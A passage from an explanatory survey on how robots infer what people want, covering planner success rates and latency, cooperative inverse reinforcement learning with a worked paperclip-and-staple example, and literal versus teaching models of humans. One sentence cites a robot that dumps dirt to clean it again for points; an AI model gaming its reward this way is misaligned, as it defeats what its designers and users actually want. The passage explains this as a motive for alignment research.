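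The success rate depended heavily on how much of the activity the images showed. It was 99.1% when only the last action was missing and 84.5% when up to three were missing. It fell to 25.5% when the person was going to move two objects and the images showed only the first. A better model might not solve that last problem. If someone has put one book away and four other objects are equally likely to be next, any guess has a 25% chance of being right, so the robot should ask.

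Speed is also a limit, because GPT-5.6 Sol typically took 6.4 seconds to respond even at its lowest reasoning setting, and Alice could cross much of the room in that time. The planner also decided what the simulated person would do after the images ended, so the experiment did not test how the robot would cope with someone who acted differently.

A smaller model trained for the purpose can be faster. The model in *I See What You Want* needs about 0.7 seconds to infer what the operator of a remote-controlled robot wants, while the larger models tested needed 1.9 to 3.5 seconds. In five physical tasks, the robot used the inferred goal to take over from the operator. Operators spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o inferred the goal, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. However, the operator controls every movement of the robot until it takes over, whereas Alice controls only her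 own movements, which depend partly on Rob's.

### When the person knows that the robot is learning

In most of these methods, the robot tries to learn while the person simply does the task. But if Alice knows that Rob is unsure, she can help him. When two boxes stand in the same corner, she could turn towards hers early, even if this makes her path a step longer. The extra step is worthwhile if it keeps Rob from going to the wrong box.

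Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward:

reward = R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ)

The parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both see the state and each other's actions. Both earn more if the robot learns θ, so both have a reason to communicate. Teaching, asking and pushing a shared load in the desired direction can all be moves in this game.

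Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if the robot were not there. An example from the study shows why acting this way can be a poor way to teach. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Working alone, the human should make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects her to maximise her own output would infer from two staples that θ is somewhere below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. One of each leads to a total of 51 whatever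 θ is, while two staples lead to 92 × (1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the game as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of making an AI system act in line with what people want. Designers can easily get a fixed reward wrong. For example, a robot that earns points for cleaning up dirt may dump the dirt and clean it up again. In the game, the robot tries to maximise the human's reward while still learning what that reward is. It does not adopt her desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee, it should bring her some.

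The definition assumes that the human knows θ and that θ never changes. But Alice might not have decided which box she wants, or might discover while carrying the first one that she prefers a different route. In either case, she has no fixed reward to teach. The best pair of strategies also requires the human and the robot to coordinate in advance on what their actions will mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how the two would do this independently.

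The robot also needs the right model of how the human teaches. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees a person on the pavement. If it takes her behaviour literally, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 33%. If it assumes she is teaching, it puts the probability at zero, which is a serious mistake if she was just going somewhere.

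Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared reward, it is safer for a robot to take people literally than to expect them to teach. A literal robot does at least as well with a person who teaches as with a literal person, because the teacher chooses actions that improve the result with a literal robot. When the person is literal, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because taking a literal person literally is the best response.

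They also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would watch. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the robot that expected teaching, though the difference was not significant. One reason may be that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of these people. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) cites evidence that inverse reinforcement learning can benefit when people deliberately show what they are doing. The two findings are compatible because a robot can benefit from teaching without assuming that everyone teaches.

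Interaction does not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe between a person's reward and how she makes decisions, because that ambiguity would remain even if Rob knew what she would do in every situation. When Alice says she wants the left box, Rob still has to assume that people usually say what they want.
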